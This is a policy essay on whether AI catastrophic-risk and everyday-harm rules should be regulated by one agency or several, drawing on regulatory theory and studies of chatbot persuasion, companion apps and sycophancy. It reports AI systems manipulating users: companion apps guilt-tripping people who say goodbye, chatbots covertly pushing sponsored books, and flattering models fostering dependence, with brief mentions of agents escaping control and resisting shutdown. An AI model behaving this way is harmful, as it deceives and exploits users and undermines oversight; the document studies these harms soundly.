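In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn described how many separate decisions can produce an outcome that nobody chose. The train was the most reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in bad weather, but in ordinary weather most people preferred to drive, fly or take the bus. Because each traveller decided only about one journey, the railway lost money and ended the service, although its occasional users might together have paid enough to keep it if anyone had asked them. Gradual AI harms can arise in the same way. A letting agency that buys a slightly biased tool decides only about its own enquiries, so nobody considers whether 1,000 agencies should all depend on the same model.

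Regulators could make the decision that individuals never face, but in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), the legal scholar William Buzbee explained why they may not. When a problem has many causes and several agencies could each deal with part of it, the agency that moves first has to pay for the research, defend its rules in court and withstand opposition from the companies affected. It has to share the credit if it succeeds, and another agency may do the work if it waits. Voters and campaigners don't know which agency to press, so none comes under much pressure.

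In a hypothetical case, an agency would have to spend 5 units of money and goodwill to study and reduce a gradual harm, and the work would be worth 12 units to the public. Four agencies could do it, and they would share the credit equally no matter which one did the work. Each would therefore get only 3 units of credit for spending 5, so all four wait, even though the work is worth more than twice what it requires.

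Jacob Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) distinguishes subjects that several agencies may regulate (overlap) from subjects that a legislature has assigned to no agency (underlap). Buzbee describes agencies that have the power to act but too little reason to use it, whereas in underlap no agency has the power. California's emergency-services office cannot act on harms that build up over many conversations, because SB 53 gives it no role in them. The biased letting tool in Europe is closer to Buzbee's case, since an equality body, a privacy regulator and an AI authority each have some power over part of the problem.

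Responsibility for American food safety is divided among 15 federal agencies, according to Freeman and Rossi (2012) in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*. The Food and Drug Administration covers most foods, the Department of Agriculture covers meat and poultry, and the Environmental Protection Agency limits pesticide residues. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this arrangement led to inconsistent oversight and added to safety risks. Freeman and Rossi warn that severe fragmentation can worsen systemic risk when no single agency is responsible for the whole.

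Merging agencies is probably not a general solution. Congressional committees, officials and interest groups all defend existing arrangements, and a president can't carry out a large reorganisation alone. A merger may also preserve the old divisions inside a new organisation. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress combined all or part of 22 federal agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, but disputes over who should investigate drug trafficking continued. A merged AI regulator could have a frontier division and a consumer division that never compared their files on the same model. However, its head could order them to do so, while the head of one independent agency can't give orders to another.

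Overlap also has advantages that a merger would remove. Biber (2012) points out in *The More the Merrier* that if two agencies can each act without the other, an interest group that wants to stop them must win over both. A developer could more easily avoid an investigation if there were only one AI regulator. Camacho and Glicksman (2019) argue in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* that more overlap might have stopped banks from choosing to answer only to the weakest regulator.

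Biber thinks the value of overlap depends on the agencies' goals, their professional cultures and the politics around them. That seems right, and it is compatible with both Buzbee's and Gersen's views. Two agencies may compete to regulate a popular subject and both avoid an expensive one. Gradual harms are likely to be expensive, because someone has to collect years of data before an agency can announce any success.

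### Why an agency with two goals favours one

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom supplied the main theory on the other side in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose an official divides the working day between two equally tiring tasks, one rewarded at *w*₁ per hour and the other at *w*₂. The official will do some of each only if *w*₁ equals *w*₂, since otherwise every hour is better spent on the task with the higher reward. If nobody can measure the second task, *w*₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first draws time away from the second. For example, a teacher with a bonus for test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

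An employer has two main ways to discourage workers from neglecting a task that is hard to measure. It can pay a flat salary, which weakens the incentive to neglect that task but also the incentive to work hard on the measured one. Or it can give the tasks to different people, so that whoever does the hard-to-measure work has no better-rewarded task to turn to. The second option is a direct argument for separate agencies.

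Biber applied this reasoning to government in an earlier article, *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argued that when an agency's goals conflict, it will tend to sacrifice the ones that are harder to measure. For example, a land agency can count the timber it sells more easily than the wildlife it saves. One of his remedies is to have a second agency watch the first. He distinguishes an agency that can only lobby another from one that can veto its decisions, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service effectively can when a federal project threatens an endangered species.

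The Minerals Management Service is the standard American example of the danger of giving one regulator many goals. The agency, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore oil fields, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A national commission concluded in 2011 that raising revenue had become the agency's dominant objective. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's theory well. The agency could report its revenue to the dollar, but a year without accidents was weak evidence of good safety work, because most years passed without accidents even when the work was careless.

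The Interior Department split the agency into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. This removed the conflict between goals but didn't by itself produce a good safety regulator. In 2016 GAO reported that the new safety bureau's restructuring had failed to fix long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

The agency is also an imperfect model for a merged AI regulator, because one of its goals was to earn money from the industry it policed. It would be a closer parallel to an AI regulator that also had to promote the industry. A regulator that handled both AI catastrophes and discrimination would have two protective goals, which compete mainly for staff. The UK Financial Services Authority is a better comparison in this respect, because it supervised both banks' solvency and their treatment of customers.

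### A merged AI regulator with 100 staff

Suppose a merged regulator has 100 staff to divide between sudden incidents and gradual harms. In either area, *n* staff prevent 100√*n* units of harm, so each extra person prevents slightly less harm than the last. The best division is 50 staff for each area. But the legislature can see all the benefit of work on incidents and only a third of the benefit of work on gradual harms. A regulator that wants to impress the legislature will choose the division with the most visible benefit.

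| Division of staff | Incident harm prevented | Gradual harm prevented | Total prevented | Total the legislature sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on incidents, 50 on gradual harms | 707 | 707 | 1,414 | 943 |
| 90 on incidents, 10 on gradual harms | 949 | 316 | 1,265 | 1,054 |

The regulator moves 40 people to incidents and appears to improve, but it now prevents about 11% less harm overall. Protection against gradual harms falls by more than half, which can happen even if nobody in the regulator thinks those harms are unimportant.

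A merged regulator would not necessarily prioritise preventing catastrophes. Suppose good supervision halves the yearly chance of an AI disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of five years without a disaster rises only from about 90% to 95%, so legislators would usually see no disaster either way. Individual complaints are much easier to count, and a regulator that reported how many it had resolved might let its work on both disasters and gradual harms decline.

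Separate agencies with fixed budgets would prevent this shift of staff, but so would a law that reserved part of a merged agency's budget for each goal. Neither would help if the legislature funds only what it can measure. Colorado budgeted only four-tenths of a staff position for its act on automated decisions, and this was not the result of a merger.

In the same example, separation can also leave a gradual harm outside both agencies' mandates. Neither agency then assigns anyone to it, and they prevent none of it. A merged regulator that neglects the harm would still have ten staff working on it, who would prevent 316 units. If the legislature expressly gave the harm to one agency with 50 staff of its own, that agency would prevent 707 units. Merging therefore helps most when legislators can't say in advance which harms to assign.

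### The case for separate AI regulators

Everyday-harm laws cover thousands of employers, lenders and software companies, but catastrophic-risk laws cover very few developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten. A frontier regulator needs people who can test whether a model helps someone build a pathogen or break into a network, while an investigator of biased hiring needs to know employment law and statistics. Few people could do both jobs, though a large agency could employ both kinds of expert.

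Secrecy needs may be harder to reconcile. Publishing exactly how a model gave useful advice about a weapon could help the next attacker, but rejected job applicants need to know about a biased tool before they can complain. If a merged agency applied its strictest secrecy rules to all its files, discrimination cases would be harder to bring, and if it relaxed those rules, it might lose developers' cooperation. It could keep two sets of rules, but then its divisions would face some of the same barriers to sharing information as separate agencies.

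Maldonado defends the split in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. She argues that frontier laws should cover the exceptional risks that come from a model's capabilities, while other laws cover harms from the way people use AI systems. She warns against making the frontier category a "catch-all", because one that is too broad would impose unnecessary costs on developers of harmless models and make the regime lose its focus. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that more than 200 notable models will pass California's computing threshold by 2030, so the category may grow even if legislators add no new harms to it.

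Maldonado's distinction between building and using AI works well for a lender that misapplies a credit score. It works less well for a chatbot that has learned in training to flatter its users, because the harm comes from both the model and the way people use it. She recommends that the laws refer to each other where appropriate, and a case like the chatbot's would need those cross-references.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would apply frontier rules to any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research or computing each year. They argue that a threshold based on each model's training computation misses models that become capable in other ways. OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding in 2024, yet it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. Company-wide rules could also cover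 dangers unrelated to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging the systems that keep models safe.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal concerns new and severe risks from the most advanced systems. It leaves out specialised software, such as programs that process insurance claims, and they note that many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. But a regulator that supervised a whole company would be unusually well placed to notice gradual harm, because it could add up injuries across all of a developer's products, including an assistant with 200 million users. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose this, but one of their main reasons for frontier regulation is that it would help the public and officials understand uncertain risks, which also applies to slow harms.

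### Liability for small accidents and for disasters

General law can also give a developer less incentive to prevent disasters than everyday accidents, even when the expected harm is the same. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and in one year its products cause 500,000 accidents costing $1,000 each, or $500 million in all. If the victims can prove their claims, the company can pay every one of them, so it has good reason to prevent the accidents. Now suppose it instead faces a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is still $500 million, but the company can never pay more than its assets, so its expected liability is only $50 million and it has a tenth of the incentive to be careful.

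Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines whether insurers could correct such weak incentives by inspecting companies and charging careless ones more. He finds less scope for this with small risks and accidents involving a company's own customers, because a company that sells a faulty product already loses sales as well as facing liability. He finds more scope with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, so he suggests making insurance compulsory for those but not for routine risks. Companies couldn't meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it didn't fund the research.

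There is a case for different rules for small accidents and disasters, but gradual harms differ from both. Customers can't punish a company for an injury they haven't noticed, and few will sue over $10. So a developer that could easily pay for the damage may still have little incentive to prevent it. Compulsory insurance wouldn't help much, because an insurer has no reason to monitor losses that never become claims. A public regulator would have to make these harms visible before it could address them.

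### The case for regulating AI as a whole

Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest reply to proposals for separate regimes. They use "systemic regulation" to mean rules for AI as a technology, starting during research and development, in addition to rules for particular uses. They begin with features that all advanced systems share. Training can produce abilities that the developers didn't intend, nobody fully understands how the systems work inside, and people can copy them cheaply. Developers also struggle to make systems pursue the intended goals. That failure may produce both a biased recruitment tool and an agent that escapes its developer's control, so oversight of training could reduce both dangers.

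Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) make the practical case in a shorter article, *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Their main example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can check for toxic answers and reveal how much dangerous information a model contains. They add that legislators can more easily amend a law already written for present harms than write a new one when more advanced systems arrive.

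Red teaming is good evidence that the regimes could share tests, but weaker evidence that they should share a regulator, since one agency could require the tests and send the results to another. Red teaming also suits dangers that appear within a few conversations. A tester who spends an afternoon trying to extract a weapon recipe will learn little about how a year of ordinary use affects someone's judgement. For gradual harms, the more useful part of their proposal is continued oversight after release.

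They also made a political argument in 2024, warning that calls for regulation would probably fail if supporters couldn't agree on why AI was dangerous. Three states have since passed frontier AI laws, and states have continued to pass separate laws on chatbots and automated decisions. Supporters evidently didn't need to agree to pass the two kinds of law one at a time. They may still need to agree to pass a law that combines the two, or to address harms that neither group treats as a priority.

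### The UK institute changes its name

The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Its early plans covered dangerous capabilities, loss of control and effects on society. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

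Kyle's statement was at least partly true of gradual harms, since the institute's researchers continued to study political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. Work on bias was the clearer loss. Holmström and Milgrom's theory doesn't explain that loss well, because researchers can measure bias in a set of hiring decisions more easily than the risk of losing control of a future model. Politics is a likelier explanation. The announcement came days after the British government declined to sign an international declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked excessive regulation.

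The episode illustrates a weakness of broad mandates that the theory of measurement leaves out. A government can remove one of a body's goals by announcing new priorities, especially if no statute protects that goal. Discrimination remained illegal in Britain whatever the institute studied, because a separate statute and regulator covered it. The case is only a partial test, since the institute does research and cannot regulate companies.

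### A count of existing rules

If divided mandates cause neglect of gradual harms, existing rules should cover those harms less than sudden ones. An independent comparison published online in 2026 provides a rough check. Its author scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks, company policies and international declarations on 29 kinds of risk. A document scored 0 if it ignored a risk, 1 if it mentioned it, 2 if it contained specific provisions, and 3 if it also provided for enforcement. The average score was 0.64. The table classifies the author's eight categories of risk by how quickly the harm usually develops.

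| Category of risk | Average score | Usual course |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | Sudden |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 | Gradual |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 | Sudden |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 | Either |
| Information and knowledge | 0.62 | Gradual |
| Operations and infrastructure | 0.48 | Sudden |
| People and society | 0.35 | Gradual |
| Economy | 0.30 | Gradual |

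Gradual harms score worse, with a simple average of 0.53 against 0.75 for sudden ones. The pattern isn't consistent, because the governance category, which includes companies' growing influence over their regulators, comes second. The 11 risks with almost no coverage are also mixed, including the loss of human skills but also deceptive models and the lack of plans for an international AI crisis.

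Voluntary company policies account for much of the difference. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI score 2.3, 2.3 and 2.0 on security. Without them, the average security score falls from 0.73 to about 0.49 across the remaining 18 documents. The economic average would rise slightly, to about 0.33, if OpenAI's framework scores as low in that category as the other two. The gap between the two categories would then shrink from 0.43 to about 0.16. Companies wrote those three frameworks to deal with severe risks, so the lack of attention to jobs in them is weak evidence of how governments have divided the law.

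The scores should be interpreted cautiously. One person assigned them, though the author published the supporting excerpts so that others could challenge them. The average gives a law and a declaration equal weight, and it counts one enforceable rule as much as three passing mentions. The EU AI Act scores only 0.5 on security, perhaps because much of the detail on weapons and cyberattacks is in the separate Code of Practice. The author also chose documents partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which favours catastrophic risks. Ordinary employment or consumer law might cover some of the harms that appear to be missing, so a low score doesn't prove that the split has caused a gap.

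MIT researchers who mapped AI governance documents by stage of development found limited coverage of both societal risks and risks specific to frontier AI. That makes it harder to argue that catastrophes have taken all the attention. The 21-document comparison suggests that rules cluster around risks that institutions already have tools to handle. Developers know how to red-team a model, but they have no comparable routine for measuring whether a profession is losing its skills. A merged regulator would lack that routine too, and it would have other work where it could show results.

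## Manipulation at scale

Researchers have begun to measure how chatbots influence people, which is one possible gradual harm. Their experiments cover three processes that are often grouped together as "manipulation". In a persuasion campaign, someone deliberately uses AI to change what people believe, buy or vote for. In exploitative design, a company builds a product that plays on users' emotions to keep them using it. Flattery and dependence can also develop unplanned, for example because developers train a model on users' ratings and people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

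The effects of persuasion campaigns, design tricks and flattery would build up in different ways. A campaign can slightly shift the views of millions of people and then repeat the message. A design trick adds a few minutes to each session, perhaps taking time from sleep or friends. Flattery may slowly change how a person judges their own conduct and other people's.

### How far chatbots move opinions

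The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told simply to be persuasive moved people 8.3 points more than a control group, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

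These results weaken the case for laws that identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. Ten times more training computation added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The more persuasive version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, although outside estimates put it below California's computing threshold and the other two above it. A small open model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the weaker GPT-4o, when a second program chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. Training that small model had taken less than 1% of the computation in California's threshold.

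The same month, *Nature* published a study by Lin and co-authors. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, reports that more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after roughly six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, but the comparison is loose because someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a preference scale still votes the same way.

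In a newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. It lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, which suggests that it persuades mainly by making more claims. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again after a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

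A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one conversation of about 14 minutes is small, and its importance depends on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone by *s* points and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift remains by the next one. The shift just after each conversation then approaches *s*/(1 − *r*). If *s* is 10 and *r* is 0.4, close to the one-month persistence in the *Science* study, that shift levels off at about 16.7 points and falls to 6.7 before the next conversation. Repeated conversations would therefore maintain a change in opinion but not increase it indefinitely. The formula assumes that later conversations work as well as the first and that nobody argues the other side, and these experiments tested neither assumption.

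Commercial steering produced larger effects. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4% of those using an ordinary search page that ranked such books higher, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the chatbot figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide the promotion, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and very few could tell which books it had promoted. People may take more care over a mortgage than over an e-book, but a slight loss to each customer would most easily go unnoticed in small purchases.

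### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, provide the clearest evidence of exploitative design. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play the user in six popular apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the app answered with a tactic such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hint that the user was about to miss something interesting. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger more than enjoyment.

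The same tactics made participants more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, so competition may discourage the crudest versions. Repeated use also does not prove addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

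*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions behave more like a friend and others less, and assigned each person one version. The friendlier versions began 11 points ahead on a 100-point scale of how engaging people found them, but the lead shrank to 4. Over the same month, users grew sadder about ending their conversations, and this sadness increased faster with the friendlier versions. Four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit to mental or social health. A developer who tested the friendlier model for one day would have overestimated how much people would like it and missed the growing attachment.

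### Flattery that nobody planned

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun to praise almost anything users told it, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Milder forms of manipulation were common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with either a flattering chatbot or a more balanced one. Those who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

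*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people. In a separate test, 54.6% of 500 participants chose the sycophantic chatbot over the two alternatives, so a company that dropped flattery might lose users to one that kept it.

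Ordinary use may also harm people's social lives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation, a slight change. The effect was larger among people who had held accounts for longer, but it did not vary with daily hours of use. A harm that builds up over time would produce that pattern, though people who signed up early may differ in other ways. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have deliberately called friends more often.

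In an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, moral judgements that were not their own, or actions out of line with their values. Two of the researchers also contributed to the theory of gradual disempowerment.

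Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems. Evidence that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief was rarer, at 0.048% of all conversations. Users gave the more worrying conversations above-average ratings. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

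### Weeks of evidence about years of use

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they could not follow anyone from one month to the next. The experiments do follow people, but only for weeks, and most participants are paid volunteers. Even the ten-month follow-up measured the lasting effects of a few conversations, not the effects of ten months of use. A five-year trial would have a different problem, because developers would replace the model many times before the trial ended.

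Experiments also compare people who use AI with people who use it less. If chatbots gradually made a whole society less tolerant of disagreement, the change would affect both groups, and the comparison would not show it.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents, and so underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. They call this "trajectory neglect". Their example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checked the replies separately would approve them all. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and makes alternatives harder to consider.

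The comparison with social media draws on research on feedback between users and platforms. People choose content that suits their views, the content shapes those views, and the platform adjusts what it shows next. One cited study found that users who received approval for moral outrage expressed more of it later. Chatbots could strengthen this feedback because they write a new reply for each user, infer feelings from what the user says, and may remember past conversations.

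The evidence on social media is in dispute. Li and colleagues acknowledge a study of adolescents that found social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and no change for the rest. In experiments during the 2020 American election, researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months and detected no change in political polarisation. Three months may be too short to undo years of exposure, but this is hard to test. Evidence on chatbots is also mixed. In a four-week trial that Li and colleagues discuss, the type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on users' wellbeing. Heavier users fared worse, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

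The argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of testing than as a forecast of harm. Regardless of what social media did, showing that one answer is safe is poor evidence that a thousand answers to the same person would be safe in combination.

### Persuasion campaigns and free speech

| Form of influence | US frontier laws | US consumer and chatbot laws | EU Code of Practice | AI Act's ban on manipulation |
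|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion campaigns | Not covered, apart from theft by deception | Cover deceptive selling, but little political persuasion | Developers must assess large-scale harmful manipulation | Applies if techniques are manipulative and significant harm is likely |
| Exploitative design | Not covered | Cover deceptive or unfair practices, with extra rules for companion chatbots | Possibly, if it distorts behaviour strategically and at scale | Applies if significant harm is likely |
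| Unplanned flattery and dependence | Not covered | Mostly limited to serious injuries and false claims | Developers decide whether the risk is systemic | Doubtful |

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do not cover persuasion because it is not on their list of dangerous conduct. Among the catastrophic-risk rules, only the EU Code addresses it directly, through its mandatory category of harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as including influence over many turns of conversation. The Code's safety chapter also applies the precautionary principle where scientific data are incomplete, which favours attention to slow harms. But the small model that Hackenburg and colleagues made more persuasive would probably fall outside the Code because it was trained with far too little computation.

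The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in Article 5, applies to systems of any size and has been in force since February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the practice aims to materially distort someone's behaviour or has that effect, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

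The significant-harm condition can cover gradual harm, because the Act's preamble says that harms "may be accumulated over time" and the ban covers harm to groups. But someone still has to prove the harm, and a regulator would struggle to show that a two-point shift in a voter's opinion significantly harmed that voter. A slightly worse e-book is certainly not a significant harm.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can enforce laws against deceptive business practices, and could probably act against the chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored books. These laws mostly don't cover political persuasion, because a campaign is not selling anything. California forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote, but that law doesn't restrict persuasion by a chatbot that discloses it is a bot.

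A broader law would face a serious free-speech objection. The First Amendment protects political argument more strongly than advertising, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech, but a campaign that uses a chatbot has speech rights, and so do the people who want to hear the campaign's message. A government that could decide which arguments distort beliefs could also suppress its critics. The experimental evidence strengthens this objection, because the most effective technique was supplying many factual claims, many of them true.

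Disclosure restricts speech least, so it is the remedy most likely to survive in court, but it may not do much to limit manipulation. The "Sponsored" label had no clear effect on readers' choices, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Labels may still be worth having because they show people whom to hold responsible.

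Splitting the regimes does not create a legal gap for persuasion campaigns. European catastrophic-risk rules cover campaigns that involve the most advanced models, and American consumer law covers deceptive selling. Honest political persuasion falls outside both American regimes and most general law, but joining the regimes would not remove the constitutional obstacle to regulating it.

### Consumer law and companion chatbots

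Exploitative design is easier to regulate because a rule can target a product feature without restricting opinions. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial. SB 53 has no such rule for aggregating harms. The statement also says that emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the agency would have a stronger case if it showed that users lost money rather than just time. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure their companion chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from engagement, which shows that regulators can sometimes use general law to obtain information before anyone sues.

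California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots directly. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York requires similar reminders for users of all ages.

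SB 243 does not forbid an app from making an adult feel guilty for leaving. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavier use, but legislators removed that provision. The gap therefore results from a choice about what to include in an everyday-harm law, and legislators could close it by restoring the provision, without changing SB 53. In Europe, a guilt-tripping app might break the ban on manipulation if it caused significant harm to a vulnerable user, and EU consumer law also prohibits unfair commercial practices. Exploitative design fails the test because general law already covers some of it and legislators could cover the rest within one regime.

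### Responsibility for flattery

Unplanned flattery comes closer to meeting the test. The AI Act's ban refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and the Code's category concerns strategic distortion. A model that learned to flatter because users rewarded it fits neither description well. The Code also leaves each developer to decide whether a risk to public mental health is systemic. In the United States, the FTC would have to show substantial injury from something that users say they prefer. The state lawsuits against OpenAI concern far graver injuries, and a slight drop in users' satisfaction with their friends would be much harder to build a case on.

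The first two conditions plausibly hold for mild, widespread dependence in the United States, because neither regime covers it and general law offers little help. The third depends on whether the same company trains the model and sells the assistant. If so, California could amend SB 243 to require month-long tests for sycophancy, and the split would not matter much. But if a small company builds a companion app on someone else's model, it sees how users change over time but may be unable to retrain the model, while the model's developer can retrain it but may never see the users. A joined regime could require the developer to test for sycophancy, the app's maker to measure its effects, and both to exchange the results.

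The split causes a gap here only if the harm is real. A difference of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale after three weeks would better justify a duty to measure such effects than a ban. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that such a duty is practical, since Anthropic classified its conversations without showing researchers the raw text. Following the same users over time would require stronger privacy protection.

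### OpenAI and Google draw the line differently

Companies have made similar divisions in their own policies. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk. At the highest risk level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion and kept three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

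Under the new version, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability has to meet all five criteria: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The last criterion works rather like SB 53's single-incident rule, because a slow change in public opinion is not immediate and nobody can show early on that it is irreversible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

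Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the revision as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that many problems of persuasion need a response from society but thought OpenAI should still track the capability. That seems right for extreme persuasion, because a rule against political campaigning limits what customers may do with a model, but the company cannot learn from it how persuasive its next model will be.

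In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The level applies to models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 2026 according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, still lists the category. The company tests for manipulation in experiments with human participants, though it describes the level as "exploratory" (Google DeepMind, 2026).

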